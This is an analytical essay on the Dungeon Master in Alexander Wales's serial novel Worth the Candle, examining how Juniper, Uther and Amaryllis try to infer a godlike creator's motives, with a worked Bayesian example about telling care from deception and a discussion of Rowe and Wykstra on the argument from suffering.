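# The Dungeon Master in Alexander Wales's Worth the Candle: inferring the aims of a godlike mind

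## Who is the Dungeon Master, and what does he control?

*Worth the Candle* is a fantasy novel that Alexander Wales serialised online between July 2017 and August 2021 under the pen name cthulhuraejepsen. Its hero, a Kansas teenager named Juniper Smith, finds himself on Aerb, a world made up of pieces of the tabletop games he used to run for his friends. An all-powerful being called the Dungeon Master presides over Aerb, and Juniper and his companions spend much of the novel trying to work out what he wants. The rest of this report gives away the plot, including the ending.

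The novel has 1,654,265 words in 254 chapters, according to the fan-run site TV Tropes. Variegations' *A review of the best fantasy book of all time* counts 246 chapters, and says Wales wrote the book partly as therapy, to find some catharsis over the death of an old friend. It is free to read on Royal Road and Archive of Our Own, two sites for amateur and serial fiction. Its readers gather on r/rational, a Reddit forum for rational fiction, in which characters pursue their goals by careful thought and the world's rules are consistent enough for readers to reason along with them. Such readers tend to treat a plot as a puzzle. One podcast that covered the serial a few chapters a week posted predictions headed "Everything is a Clue" beside an episode titled *Not Everything Is A Clue*.

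### Dungeon Masters at the table

In a game such as Dungeons & Dragons, each player controls one character and the Dungeon Master controls everything else. He describes the places, plays the villagers and the villains, sets the difficulty of tasks, and rules on what happens when a player tries something the rulebook does not cover. Dice add chance, but he decides when anyone rolls. The players make their own choices, though he influences them by deciding what the characters know, what they stand to gain and whom they meet. The players cannot see his notes, so they guess at his plans from what he shows them.

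Juniper was the Dungeon Master of his own gaming group, and on Aerb he uses what that taught him. In chapter 4, "Reaver", he has to find his way around the unfamiliar town of Comfort, so he works out its layout as if he had designed it. Farmers will not travel half a day to look up a deed, he reasons, so a town of this size has a courthouse, and the shire-reeve's office will be next door. The Alexander Wales Wiki, a fan encyclopedia that prints the passages it relies on, presents the scene as a reminder of why he was a Dungeon Master.

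After his best friend died, Juniper ran his games vindictively and designed one villain, Fel Seed, so that the players could not win. The group broke up over it. Fel Seed exists on Aerb exactly as Juniper made him, so when Juniper wonders what kind of person would put others through such a thing, he can draw on his memory of doing it himself.

### The story in brief

The best friend was Arthur Blum. Eight months after Arthur's death, Juniper is passing notes in an English class when he finds himself aboard a plane over Aerb, about to drop into a zone full of the undead. There he meets Amaryllis Penndraig, a princess cast out by rivals at court, and Fenn Greenglass, a half-elf archer and thief. Amaryllis becomes the group's planner. Fenn becomes Juniper's lover for a time and later dies. Five more companions join them: a dwarf who makes magical barriers, a girl named Valencia who has no soul,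 a deer-shaped nature god, a sentient house, and King Uther's last surviving knight.

Uther Penndraig is Aerb's great legend, a king who spent thirty-four years righting its wrongs and vanished five centuries ago. Amaryllis is his most direct descendant. Juniper has reason to suspect early on that he knew this king. According to the wiki's page on the chapter *Twenty Questions*, Arthur had invented a character of that name at Juniper's gaming table. Then Fenn mentions Uther's famous plays, and Juniper recognizes their plots from Earth films.

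Chapters 108 and 109, "The Dream That Skewers" and "The Veil of the World", confirm that Uther is Arthur. A scholar named Masters tests Juniper against a list of Earth names that Uther compiled, then leads him to a magic mirror that holds a recorded message from Arthur, bearded and decades older. People on Aerb believe that about a thousand of them have lost their memories to a dream of life on Earth. Masters explains that there were only ever five such cases, and that Uther had him invent the rest in the hope that Juniper or another old friend would come to ask about them.

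Long before this, in chapter 35, "Friendship is Magic", Juniper had said what he wanted in return for playing along with whoever made Aerb: "at the end of it, I want Arthur back." The novel takes its title from his next sentence. After Fenn dies, he wants her back too, but no known magic can revive her. The companions therefore keep working towards the end of the game, where they hope to gain powers they can't find on Aerb.

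### The design of the world

Five islands off the coast of Amaryllis's homeland are shaped like enormous stone fingers, with cities in the whorls of the fingerprints. Juniper thought them up in the bathtub. The novel establishes that Aerb is full of places that match his old notes, but the evidence for the Dungeon Master's role in this is what he says later. According to the character guide at TV Tropes, he tells Juniper that he made Amaryllis to be as attractive to Juniper as possible, and eventually that he created Juniper as well. By his account, then, he designed people and their desires as well as places.

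### The game layer

Whenever Juniper closes his eyes for more than three seconds, he sees a character sheet with scores for his body, mind, social abilities and luck, and a list of skills. Messages announce quests, usually after someone has told him about a problem that might involve him. He gains levels by completing quests and defeating enemies, and each level heals his wounds and gives him points he can use to make himself stronger or cleverer. The powers are real, since bystanders see the golden light that bursts from him.

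The layer also creates incentives. Juniper's skills grow with ordinary practice, faster under threat, and fastest when his life depends on them, so he benefits from danger. An unheroic choice can give him an affliction called Cowardice, which goes away when he does something brave. According to the *Game layer* article on the fan-written Alexander Wales Wiki, each new level brings a stronger burst of pleasure than the last, until he risks abandoning all rational thought in pursuit of the next one. The incentives extend to his companions, whose loyalty to him is scored. In chapter 31, "The Loyal Elf", Fenn's score is high enough to guarantee that she will never lag behind him in power.

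In chapter 10 Juniper finds a hidden page of settings. They give him a single life, and one labelled "Helldiver" sends him to a hell if he dies. Another would kill him automatically if he ever fell into a fate worse than death. He switches it off at once because he does not know who would decide what counts as one.

No one in the novel seriously doubts that the Dungeon Master runs this layer, but it is harder to tell how much of it he attends to personally. Juniper suspects that the Dungeon Master uses the joking "achievements" to remind him that his life is not his own. But when Valencia, who then had neither a soul nor a name, first joined the party, the character sheet listed her as "[Null Pointer Exception]", a programmer's error message. This suggests that the sheet was running automatically without his attention, though the message may have been another of his jokes.

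### Exclusions

Late in the story Juniper finds a loophole. One school of magic lets him sustain any temporary effect for as long as he stays awake, and he owns a magic tattoo that makes his party immune to harm for six seconds. He adds a second tattoo that removes his need for sleep. Tattoo magic then immediately stops working for him and for nearly everyone else on Aerb.

An exclusion is the sudden and permanent confinement of a magic or technology to one place or one person. Aerb has had many, including one of nuclear weapons. Another confined Doris Finch, a woman who can copy herself, to a wasteland where about nine million of her now live. Wales later wrote a companion book that describes sixty-seven of the resulting exclusion zones. Exclusions usually happen when something threatens to end the world, and Aerb probably would not have survived without them. But they also take away whole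 fields of magic that societies depended on, and they leave the people inside the zones unprotected.

Aerb's scholars do not know how exclusions work. The timing of the tattoo exclusion suggests that someone watching Juniper was responsible. So does a line in the game layer in chapter 192, "Cooldown", where the dwarf Grak is promised that he will keep his barrier magic "if warding is ever excluded". Whoever grants exemptions from a rule presumably has some control over it. This is an inference, and it does not explain every case of stalled progress on Aerb, because a group of librarians with foreknowledge also suppresses dangerous inventions directly.

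### Coincidence

When Arthur first came to Aerb, a tyrant known as the Dark Lord killed the family he had landed in, but Arthur declined to become a hero. According to the Alexander Wales Wiki, he joined a travelling theatre and spent three years writing plays based on stories from Earth, until his version of *The Fellowship of the Ring* offended the Dark Lord and he had to take up a sword. TV Tropes interprets this as the Dungeon Master's response to a player who refused to play, though the Dark Lord's anger at the play is enough to explain the events.

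The characters call such patterns the narrative, and they disagree about its strength. In chapter 120, "Deceptions", Amaryllis describes it as "a force powerful enough to shape our entire existence" and blames Fenn's death on Fenn's refusal to take it seriously. Minutes later Valencia gives Amaryllis an ordinary explanation for the death, saying that she could help only one of the two women, chose Amaryllis, and kept back a magic crown that might have got Juniper and Fenn out in time.

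However, an event with an ordinary explanation may still be the Dungeon Master's doing. Amaryllis looks exactly like Uther's daughter, and Uther was convinced that someone had arranged the likeness to keep him interested in Aerb. The epilogue proves him right and also gives a cause within the world, which is that the daughter had used magic items to be reborn repeatedly into the family line. The Dungeon Master admits to arranging some things like this, including the circumstances that make Juniper a possible love interest for all of his companions. He also maintains that story logic matters much less than they think. A reader can therefore only suspect him of arranging any particular stroke of luck.

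### Appearances in person

The Dungeon Master shows himself in the form of a bearded man in his thirties with a slightly crooked nose. When he introduces himself, Juniper beats the body to death. The meeting really happens in the story, and Amaryllis later refers to the attempted killing.

Other sightings are less certain. Chapter 120 opens in a Kansas burger restaurant, where Juniper's old friends are arguing about why stories so often kill off the hero's girlfriend. Fenn, who never saw Kansas, slides into the booth. A man at the next table, whose shirt reads "No More Mr. Dice Guy", joins the discussion, shoots Fenn in the forehead, and tells Juniper, "Wasn't me." Then Juniper wakes. The scene may be a visit in which the Dungeon Master denies responsibility for Fenn's death. But Juniper is under a curse that causes bad dreams, so it may instead come from his own grief and anger.

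The Dungeon Master may also go about in disguise. Game masters sometimes play a character of their own alongside the players, and Uther came to believe that his companion Vervain was such a character. In chapter 126, "Ever Onward", Juniper concludes that Uther almost certainly killed Vervain because of this belief. Juniper thinks the theory fits what he knows of Vervain's conveniently flexible powers, but he allows that Uther may have been wrong.

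### The hells

The fate of Aerb's dead turns the characters against the Dungeon Master more than anything else. Aerb has some nine thousand hells and, as far as anyone can tell, no heaven. However a person lived, their soul goes to a hell unless the living extract it from the body and destroy it. Demons and devils torture the souls there forever, and the torture grows worse with time. These infernals understand morality perfectly well. According to TV Tropes, they hurt people because without mortal suffering they live in a grey boredom.

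Most of Aerb's peoples therefore see the destruction of a soul as a mercy, and a death that nobody attends to as the worst thing that can happen. Grak ran away from an arranged marriage, and while he was gone a gas leak killed everyone in his hometown. No one was left to save their souls from the hells, so they were all damned.

The usual religious defences do poorly here. The hells cannot be a punishment, because they take the kind and the cruel alike. Aerb's origin in Juniper's imagination doesn't excuse the Dungeon Master much either. Juniper invented horrors for a tabletop game in Kansas, and they hurt nobody until someone else made them real. The best point in the Dungeon Master's favour is Valencia. After the game layer made her Juniper's loyal companion, she gained the power to devour infernals, who had until then been practically immortal, and she became the first real threat to the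 hells in centuries. Whoever permits the torture also gave Juniper a way to fight it, though only after a very long time and through a girl whom demons had possessed at random all her life.

### An optimizer with unknown aims

An optimizer is an agent that steers events towards outcomes it ranks highly. The Dungeon Master fits the steering part of this definition well. He chose how Aerb began, he rewards Juniper for some kinds of behaviour and penalizes others, and he very probably closes off tricks that would make the game too easy. Because he set both the rules and the starting conditions, he can steer events even if, as he claims, he rarely intervenes.

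The outcomes he ranks highly are harder to infer. He seems to prefer a brave Juniper to a passive one and a hard fight to a loophole, but those are preferences about how the game goes, and they would suit very different purposes. A teacher who wanted to toughen a pupil might set things up this way, as might a sadist who liked his victims hopeful. For most of the novel, Juniper and his companions cannot tell whether the Dungeon Master is one, the other, or something else.

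## How do the characters work out what he wants?

The Dungeon Master seldom explains himself, so the characters have to infer what he wants from what he does. Uther treats events on Aerb as a story and predicts them from the conventions of stories. Juniper asks what he would have done if he had been running the game himself. Amaryllis tries to imagine what sort of man the Dungeon Master is, and reasons from the life and tastes such a man would have.

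Each approach depends on an assumption about him that the characters cannot get from his actions, because different motives could produce the same event. If an enemy turns up at the worst possible moment, he may be an author who wanted suspense, a game master who wanted a fair challenge, or a grieving man who wanted someone to face a loss.

### Uther's theory of stories

Uther set out his theory in a book, *Degenerate Cycles*, which Amaryllis explains to her companions in chapter 118, "Breaking Loose". In it, he argues that the end of one story provides the start of another. For example, a farmhand defeats the Dark Lord whose army killed his family, which ends that story. But his victory leads the neighbouring kingdoms to unite, or it turns out that the Dark Lord had secret backers, and the hero has to set out again. Amaryllis adds that the dangers naturally grow as this goes on. The book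 uses only bland hypothetical cases, though the farmhand's history is very close to Uther's own.

Uther considers three ways a person might escape. The person could hand the leading role to someone else, as an ageing hero does to his son, but then the son would have the same problem. He could close every open story so completely that nothing could follow, perhaps by resolving whatever began them all. In Uther's case, that beginning would have been his arrival on Aerb, and Amaryllis thinks he escaped this way when he vanished. Or the person could suffer a defeat from which he could not recover.

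Several of Uther's old associates on Aerb take the last option very seriously. They formed a group to deal with Uther if he returned, and they regard Juniper as the same danger in a new form. They have considered killing Juniper with a nuclear weapon. Amaryllis tells them that this would probably not end the cycle, because the "Helldiver" setting implies that his story would continue in a hell. She proposes that they help him become so powerful that every remaining conflict is trivial and no new story can begin.

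Both sides argue from the same book, yet one wants Juniper dead and the other wants him nearly omnipotent. This is a serious weakness in the method, because stories have so many conventions that almost any outcome will fit one of them afterwards, and the characters can't use them to predict which outcome to expect. In chapter 117, "Beast of Burden", Juniper and Fenn break up the night before a dangerous negotiation, and Amaryllis calls the timing "both unfortunate and suspicious". When Juniper asks whether she suspects narrative, she says she doesn't know. A breakup just before the big confrontation is a familiar plot, but couples under strain also break up in ordinary life.

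Uther's experience also may not apply to anyone else. Juniper tells the group that Uther "got strictly structured narratives", that his own treatment has been freer, and that the Dungeon Master has said Juniper can fail. If Juniper is right, Uther may have understood his own life well, but what he learned from it may not help explain Juniper's.

### Why Uther killed Vervain

Vervain was the old mage who took Arthur in after he fled the Dark Lord and who taught him much of what he knew. Uther later killed him and put the letters "DMPC" on his grave. In chapter 126 Juniper explains to Uther's surviving associates that the letters stand for "Dungeon Master Player Character", which is what Uther took Vervain to be.

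The chapter opens with a memory of Juniper's friends in Kansas arguing about the term. Arthur says that such a character belongs fully to the party, unlike a patron or a villain. Juniper's rule was that the character should make no decisions for the group, because the person playing him is bound to be biased. On Aerb, Juniper imagines a much more sinister version, in which the Dungeon Master takes over Vervain's body to steer events from inside the party. He thinks a suspicion of this kind was the motive for the killing.

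The evidence against Vervain was that his powers were conveniently flexible and that he appeared just when a frightened fugitive needed a teacher. Raven, the knight who kept Uther's records, says the meeting always struck her as unnatural, but she also points out that Vervain had been tracking the Dark Lord's forces and so was quite likely to run into someone fleeing from them. She does not see how anybody could detect a disguise worn by a being so powerful, or how Uther could have gathered enough evidence to kill the man who had taught him so much, and Juniper has no good answer.

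He then begins to wonder about his own companions. The most likely suspect is Solace, a druid who practises the same flower magic as Vervain and whose powers also seem to have few fixed limits. But she joined the party late, was never one of his closest confidants, and was dead for much of the adventure. He doesn't really believe it, but the thought stays with him through the next meeting. Uther's test is unreliable because any useful friend with flexible abilities will look guilty.

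Uther also seems to have had little to gain. If he was wrong, he murdered his teacher. Even if he was right, he only deprived an all-powerful being of one body, and he may have killed a real man whom that being was using.

### Juniper's experience as a game master

Juniper's method has a better record, at least with practical questions. In chapter 117, Amaryllis recalls Juniper arguing that some statues the party found in a prison were a trap, and says she would have walked straight into it if she had been in charge. She gives this as a reason for him to lead the group. She has read many of his rulebooks by then, but thinks they are no substitute for knowing how he used to run his games.

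Juniper also uses the method to plan. In chapter 171, "Blood is Thicker Than Water", he looks back at the quest that led to Fenn's death and sees how a clever game master could have made it easier for a party that arrived sooner. Uther's old associates would have been less alert, and the scholar Masters would have had less bad news to frighten him. Juniper then asks whether another quest, inside an exclusion zone, will also get harder if they put it off. He can find nothing that would make it harder, because conditions there are terrible but stable. He decides to be careful anyway. The reasoning is good because he looks for a cause within the world instead of assuming that the Dungeon Master will raise the difficulty.

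Later in the chapter, Juniper applies the method to the Dungeon Master's motives. He has failed to learn water magic on his own, so Amaryllis hires a teacher, who turns out to be Aerb's version of his mother. His mother on Earth managed orders at a box factory, had bipolar disorder, and was often harsh with him, and he doesn't want to see her counterpart. She describes the constant pressure that a water mage feels from every lake and cloud. Juniper realizes that the water is like depression, and at that moment the game layer grants him the skill. They part on slightly better terms than he expected.

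Juniper first makes sure that Amaryllis did not arrange the meeting. It has an ordinary explanation, since the teacher she hired had helped stop a large storm and then passed the job to a colleague with the same qualifications. But Juniper sees "the Dungeon Master's fingerprints" on it. He guesses that the Dungeon Master made his mother a water mage so she would have a reason to travel, and put water magic on his character sheet so he would eventually need her.

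This explains convincingly how someone might have set up the meeting, but it is less helpful about why. The Dungeon Master may have wanted to help Juniper make peace with his mother, or he may have thought that an awkward reunion would make a good scene. Juniper can't settle the question by asking what he would have done, because he ran generous games for his friends before Arthur died and vindictive ones afterwards.

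He is also unwilling to act on his guesses. When Amaryllis declines to lead the party in chapter 117, he suspects that she is doing it to please the Dungeon Master, and he tells her that the party will not choose its course by guessing at the Dungeon Master's wishes. He then adds that he doesn't think the Dungeon Master wants them to choose that way, so his objection is itself partly based on a guess about those wishes.

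### Amaryllis's model of the man

The fullest account of Amaryllis's thinking comes from an unsigned short story set on the morning after the novel's ending. In it she gives Juniper a letter she had written in case she died, and explains her reasoning over breakfast. It is uncertain whether Wales wrote the story and whether it is canon. TV Tropes' *Worth the Candle* page lists two side stories and two guides to the setting, but not this story. So although the letter lays out her method in detail, it cannot establish what she believed in the novel.

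She began by assuming that the Dungeon Master was Juniper, or someone like him, but older. Aerb is full of Juniper's old campaigns, which she took as a sign of nostalgia. She then considered Arthur, who ended up unhappy and doubting that his world was real. An all-powerful being could have prevented this, so she concluded that the Dungeon Master had wanted it, or at least thought it fitting. From the nostalgia and Arthur's fate, she decided that the story was about letting go.

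She also tried to reconstruct the Dungeon Master's life. She guessed that he was in his thirties and had been to college, and she wondered what might have happened to Juniper after high school. She thought her own character was a clue. She looks exactly like Uther's daughter Dahlia, whom she takes to be the Dungeon Master's ideal of beauty, but she has no interest in sex. She suspects that he once knew somebody a little like her and was still trying to understand the experience. In her letter she says she thinks he likes her, which would make sense if he and Juniper are "kindred spirits".

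This method can explain things that the others leave out, such as why Aerb contains so much of Juniper's adolescence. It may also explain why a being who could make any world would make one so full of grief. But the evidence that the Dungeon Master resembles Juniper is weaker than it looks. By his own account, he made Amaryllis as attractive to Juniper as possible, which only required him to know Juniper's tastes, not share them. Similarly, someone who created Juniper could copy his old campaign notes without feeling nostalgic about them. Even the bearded man in his thirties who appears to Juniper fits Amaryllis's estimate only because the Dungeon Master chose to look like that.

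She is also explaining all this after a happy ending, when it is easy to remember having seen it coming. Juniper tells her that he would not have drawn the same conclusion from what they knew at the time. She had kept the theory to herself, so nobody could argue with her about it then. She thought that sharing it would disturb the narrative if it was right and do no good if it was wrong.

### The Dungeon Master's denial

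According to TV Tropes, the Dungeon Master says that narrative matters less than the characters think, but Amaryllis argues for its importance even more strongly after Fenn dies.

The Dungeon Master's denial should make the characters only slightly less confident that he relies heavily on story logic. The word of the person who runs the world would normally deserve a good deal of weight, but he might deny the theory whether or not it was true. Players who constantly ask what the plot requires can spoil a game, and Juniper already suspects that the Dungeon Master does not want the characters to think this way. If she is right, a Dungeon Master who relied heavily on story logic would have as much reason to play it down as one who hardly used it.

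Amaryllis's reaction is harder to defend. Fenn had paid little attention to narrative and she died, but one death is poor evidence for a general law, especially when Valencia's decision about whom to help already explains much of why Fenn died. Amaryllis could reply that a false belief in narrative does little harm, while ignoring a real narrative could be fatal. But that argument is weak because the belief affects what people do.

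### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Uther's old associates believe that a person like Juniper brings one disaster after another. During the meeting in chapter 118, one faction acts on this theory by releasing poison into the room. The trouble that follows ends with Fenn's death, which persuades Amaryllis to take narrative more seriously. She thus treats an attack that the theory helped to cause as evidence that the theory is true.

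Fear of endless conflict gave the group a reason to start one, but the theory was not the only cause. O'kald, the group's most hostile member, seems to have transferred an old hatred of Uther to Juniper. Valencia had also provoked O'kald on purpose, hoping that his anger would drive the moderates to her side.

In the letter, Amaryllis worries that she is doing something similar. During negotiations with Aerb's world government, she noticed that some parties would benefit from looser rules on void tools, devices linked to the approach of a monster called the Void Beast. Then there was an explosion at a void factory, and the monster began to approach faster than expected. She had foreseen this kind of time pressure and wondered whether her own dealings had caused it.

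She has the same worry about her death. She expects to die in the hells, in the fight with Fel Seed, or on the expedition after that, because she thinks something must be lost in exchange for Juniper's return. So she plans to go into the hells herself, and admits that she may have "paved the path" to the death she predicts. Going to a hell is extremely dangerous in any kind of story, so dying there would not have shown that she had read the Dungeon Master correctly, though her companions might have thought it did.

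She survives all three. She was right that her gamble to rescue Juniper would need an antimatter bomb and would leave Aerb without rune magic, but she prepared the bomb herself. Her survival is the better test, because she had done a good deal to make her prediction come true and it still failed. Over breakfast she finds narrative reasons for that too, saying that her death would have distracted from the meeting with Uther and that Juniper could probably have reversed it once he had a god's powers.

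The Dungeon Master can also hear the characters' theories and might adopt one, as game masters sometimes do when a player's idea is better than what they had planned. Amaryllis could then be right about what happens next but wrong about what he had originally wanted.

### When the agent controls the evidence

The characters can't count on the Dungeon Master leaving clues by mistake, since he made the world, the game layer and, by his own account, Juniper himself. He also decides which messages arrive and which coincidences have an innocent explanation. Most of the characters don't even hear from him directly. When Amaryllis tells the group what he has said about winning the game, O'kald answers, "So he says," where "he" is Juniper. The letter makes much the same point, since Amaryllis has never spoken to the Dungeon Master and has only Juniper's word for what he promised.

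The difficulty is easier to see with numbers, though the ones here are invented and do not come from the novel. Suppose Amaryllis considers three hypotheses about the Dungeon Master: he cares about Juniper (probability 0.4), he wants an entertaining story (0.4), or he is a deceiver pretending to care (0.2).

She updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. She multiplies each one by the likelihood, which is how probable the event she has just seen would be if that hypothesis were true. She then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

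Juniper is rescued at the last moment. A Dungeon Master who cared about him would save him, but so would one who wanted to entertain and needed him for the next chapter, or one who was only pretending to care. If the rescue is equally likely under all three hypotheses, it doesn't change their probabilities.

Then the Dungeon Master performs an act of mercy that adds little to the story. Amaryllis puts the likelihood of this act at 0.6 if he cares, 0.2 if he wants entertainment, and 0.6 if he is a deceiver. The first and last figures are the same because a skilled deceiver does what a caring person would do.

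| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood of the mercy | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He cares about Juniper | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| He wants an entertaining story | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| He is a deceiver posing as caring | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.44, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Caring and entertainment started out equally likely, and caring is now three times as likely as entertainment. But caring is still twice as likely as deception, as it was before the act of mercy. Amaryllis also has to raise her probability of deception from 0.2 to 0.27.

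Further kind acts do not help Amaryllis tell a caring Dungeon Master from a deceptive one. After a second such act, the probabilities are about 0.62 for caring, 0.07 for entertainment and 0.31 for deception. If the kindness continues indefinitely, the entertainment hypothesis all but disappears, while caring approaches two thirds and deception one third. To separate those two, she would need to see something that a caring Dungeon Master was more likely to do than a deceiver. Among people, an expensive gift can be such evidence, because a swindler will rarely give away more than he hopes to steal. The Dungeon Master can make anything he likes and loses nothing by giving it away, so his gifts don't tell her much.

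## Do the characters have reason to trust him?

The characters can comply with the Dungeon Master, doing what he seems to want, without trusting him to act well. Juniper learns to comply almost at once. Soon after landing on Aerb, he runs away from a girl surrounded by the undead, and the game layer gives him the Cowardice affliction. He thinks running was rational. But in chapter 3, "Solely Responsible", in a passage that the Alexander Wales Wiki prints, he reasons that if the game will punish him for not being a hero, heroism may be the better choice. He would have the same reason to comply whether a kind or a cruel being had set the penalty.

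Complying with the Dungeon Master is also difficult, because the characters don't know what he wants from them. In chapter 85, "The Great Train Robbery", Amaryllis wishes they could track experience points and plan around them. Juniper tells her that he used to award them to his players for whatever they had set out to do, and never meant them as a reason to look for fights. She wonders whether they should then do as they like and ignore the Dungeon Master.

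### The confrontation

When the Dungeon Master introduces himself, Juniper asks him about the problem of pain, the question of why a good and all-powerful creator would allow suffering. Juniper then beats the Dungeon Master's body to death. According to TV Tropes, he accuses the Dungeon Master during the beating of being directly responsible for all the horrors of Aerb.

In a passage that readers have copied into Goodreads' *Worth the Candle Quotes*, Juniper tells his companions that the Dungeon Master "was kind of a dick about it", so Juniper killed him. He reports the tone of the answer but no argument from it. He has two memories of the meeting, only one of which seems to end in the killing, and he considers the conversation productive overall. The Dungeon Master was not really dead, so he probably started the conversation again.

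Amaryllis is appalled. She had hoped Juniper had been diplomatic, and she asks sarcastically how anyone could have foreseen that an all-seeing being would survive being punched. But she does not say that Juniper's accusation was unfair. She objects that he was imprudent, and that objection would apply just as well if the Dungeon Master were a monster.

The Dungeon Master kept talking to Juniper after the beating, which is slightly encouraging, because a vindictive being might have punished Juniper. But the attack had not harmed the Dungeon Master, so he did not need to be very forgiving to overlook it.

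According to Amaryllis's letter, the Dungeon Master suggested that Juniper might become a god if he reached the end of the game. This is the most important thing he tells Juniper, but it is not a guarantee, and he has also told Juniper that he can fail.

### His likeness to Juniper

One reason to trust the Dungeon Master is that he seems a lot like Juniper, who is trying to be a good person. Juniper considers this in *Chapter 146*, "Terrors of the Black Age". He has been reading notes on the games that another Juniper, born on Aerb, ran for his own friends. He feels a sense of loss for this boy he never met, wonders whether the Dungeon Master looks at him the same way, and decides "Probably not, given the torture".

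Later in the same chapter, Amaryllis gives Raven a copy of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem about a monster. Raven goes pale because she recognizes in it about a dozen of the worst things on Aerb. Juniper had used the poem for the vindictive campaign he ran after Arthur died, and Fel Seed came from that campaign too. When she asks what happened, he says he wasn't in a great place. If the Dungeon Master resembles Juniper, he may resemble Juniper as he was when he ran that campaign.

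Even a decent version of Juniper might be dangerous to live under. In Kansas, Juniper felt free to invent horrors for his games because he thought of the people in them as fictional. A Dungeon Master who thought of Aerb's people the same way could be kind to his friends, fond of Juniper, and untroubled by the hells.

### His record of help

The Dungeon Master has helped Juniper. A good example is in chapter 36, when Juniper raises his mental scores and gets a warning that the change has pushed his personality past a safe limit. According to the wiki, the game layer then stops making him cleverer and gives him knowledge instead, so that he remains himself. Someone who cared only about having a powerful hero could have left this protection out. But a game master needs it too, because he would lose his player if Juniper became a different person.

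Other help has obvious limits. When the first of Juniper's companions dies, the party revives her at great sacrifice, and he gets a warning in the game layer not to "expect it to be so easy" next time. A magic backpack can produce his birth certificate and his favourite hat from Earth, but when he asks for his old game notes, which would tell him about the dangers ahead, he gets a slip of paper that reads "this test is not open book". The Dungeon Master helps only as far as he can without spoiling the challenge, as one would expect from someone who wanted a good game, whether or not he also wanted Juniper to be happy.

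In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Valencia says that whatever a person does for someone in their power is tainted by that power. She thinks the best the powerful person can do is pretend the power does not exist and hope for trust. The Dungeon Master's joking achievements show that he does not even try to hide his power.

The Dungeon Master's record also includes Juniper's friend Arthur. As Uther, Arthur had powers and victories, but his troubles never ended, and his lovers, according to TV Tropes, tended to get killed. If Juniper counts his own good fortune as evidence of how the Dungeon Master treats people, he has to count Arthur's misery too.

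### The promised reward

The offer of godhood is Juniper's best reason to cooperate, since a god could close the hells and bring back the dead. It also gives him reason to wonder whether the Dungeon Master wants these things. But Juniper cannot check whether the offer is real until the end of the game, and by then he will have done everything the Dungeon Master wanted from him.

The end also appears to lie beyond the Long Stairs, a passage in Fel Seed's territory through which Juniper thinks Uther tried to return to Earth. In the Kansas game, a player struck Fel Seed with a legendary sword on the best possible roll, and the blow did nothing because Fel Seed had made the sword. If the Dungeon Master copied this unbeatable villain faithfully, he could promise any reward without expecting to grant it.

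### Suffering and unseen reasons

The suffering on Aerb is the main evidence against trusting the Dungeon Master. Philosophers have long debated what this kind of evidence proves. In 1979 William Rowe asked readers to imagine a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies after several days of agony. Its suffering seems to produce no good that an all-powerful being could not have achieved more gently. Rowe argued that there is probably no such good, and therefore probably no all-powerful and perfectly good God.

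Stephen Wykstra replied in a 1984 paper, *The Humean Obstacle to Evidential Arguments from Suffering*, that "I see no reason for this" supports "there is no reason for this" only if we could expect to see the reason if it existed. Someone who looks around a room and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but seeing no fleas is little evidence that there are none. Wykstra compared our grasp of God's purposes to a month-old baby's grasp of its parents'. This position is called skeptical theism because it combines belief in God with doubt about our ability to judge his reasons.

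Applied to Aerb, the argument would be that Juniper cannot see a good reason for the hells but should not expect to, since he is about seventeen and the Dungeon Master made the universe. If this is right, the hells are only weak evidence against the Dungeon Master's goodness.

Wykstra's argument would still give Juniper no reason to trust the Dungeon Master. Skeptical theists usually have other grounds for thinking that God is good, such as scripture or religious experience, and use the argument to defend that belief. The characters don't already believe that the Dungeon Master is good, so if they set aside the hells as evidence, they are left with only his ambiguous kindnesses and his untested promise.

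The argument also conflicts with the hope that the Dungeon Master is like Juniper. If he is the nostalgic man Amaryllis imagines, Juniper should be able to follow much of his thinking, so Juniper's failure to find a good reason for the hells is some evidence that there isn't one. If the Dungeon Master is as far above Juniper as a parent is above a baby, Juniper should give the hells little weight as evidence against him, but he also can't take much comfort from the likeness.

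A common objection to skeptical theism is that it would excuse anything. If the Dungeon Master doubled the number of hells tomorrow, his defender could again say that he might have reasons nobody else can see. A skeptical theist can answer that the argument covers only beings whose reasons we cannot expect to understand, so it does not excuse a human torturer. This is a fair answer for human cases, but it does not help the characters, because the Dungeon Master is the kind of being the argument covers.

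The argument also undermines trust in his promises. Erik Wielenberg pointed out in 2010 that if God may have unknown reasons to permit terrible suffering, he may equally have unknown reasons to lie. A defender of the Dungeon Master who says his reasons for allowing torture are beyond understanding can't then assume he is being honest about godhood.

Rowe also replied that loving parents who have to let a child suffer for reasons it cannot understand will usually stay with the child and comfort it. This applies well to the confrontation, in which Juniper asked the Dungeon Master about the suffering directly and came away thinking he had been unpleasant about it.

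### The setting Juniper turned off

Juniper most clearly refuses to trust whoever runs the game when he turns off the setting that would kill him to spare him a fate worse than death. That setting is probably "Dead-man's Switch", which the wiki's table shows as off.

Juniper's worry about who would judge such a fate is reasonable, because people disagree about what counts as one. He might prefer to live through years of pain if he had some hope of rescue, and a judge with a different standard could kill him on the first day. The judge might also be an automatic rule with a bad definition. He would have reason to worry even if he thought the Dungeon Master meant well.

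The Dungeon Master can kill Juniper whenever he likes, even with the setting off. Turning it off only means that Juniper has not agreed in advance to be killed. It also removes some protection, because he may now be trapped in torment with no way to die. But the "Helldiver" setting is still on, so death would probably have sent him to a hell anyway.

This danger becomes real after the party's first attempt on Fel Seed. Amaryllis believes Juniper has died, but she does not know whether he is in a hell or trapped somewhere else. He is in the Omega Hell, and according to TV Tropes he has to fly a helicopter to reach the exit, a skill he had expected to need since arriving on Aerb. If a well-meaning judge had been able to end his existence, he would have missed the rescue and everything that followed.

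### Amaryllis's gamble

In the unsigned story, Amaryllis spends about three years preparing that rescue. Her plan includes dropping an antimatter bomb, built with rune magic, on Fel Seed's city, and she is almost certain that this will get rune magic excluded for everyone. She admits in her letter that the plan makes no sense in ordinary terms. The plan depends largely on Juniper's report that he might become a god.

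An exclusion can be catastrophic. In chapter 146, Raven describes an ancient people called the Gomerons, who all relied on a magical improvement to their minds. When it failed in an early form of exclusion, they dropped dead at once. Amaryllis has complained to Juniper that Aerb's world government is badly prepared for the loss of a major magic.

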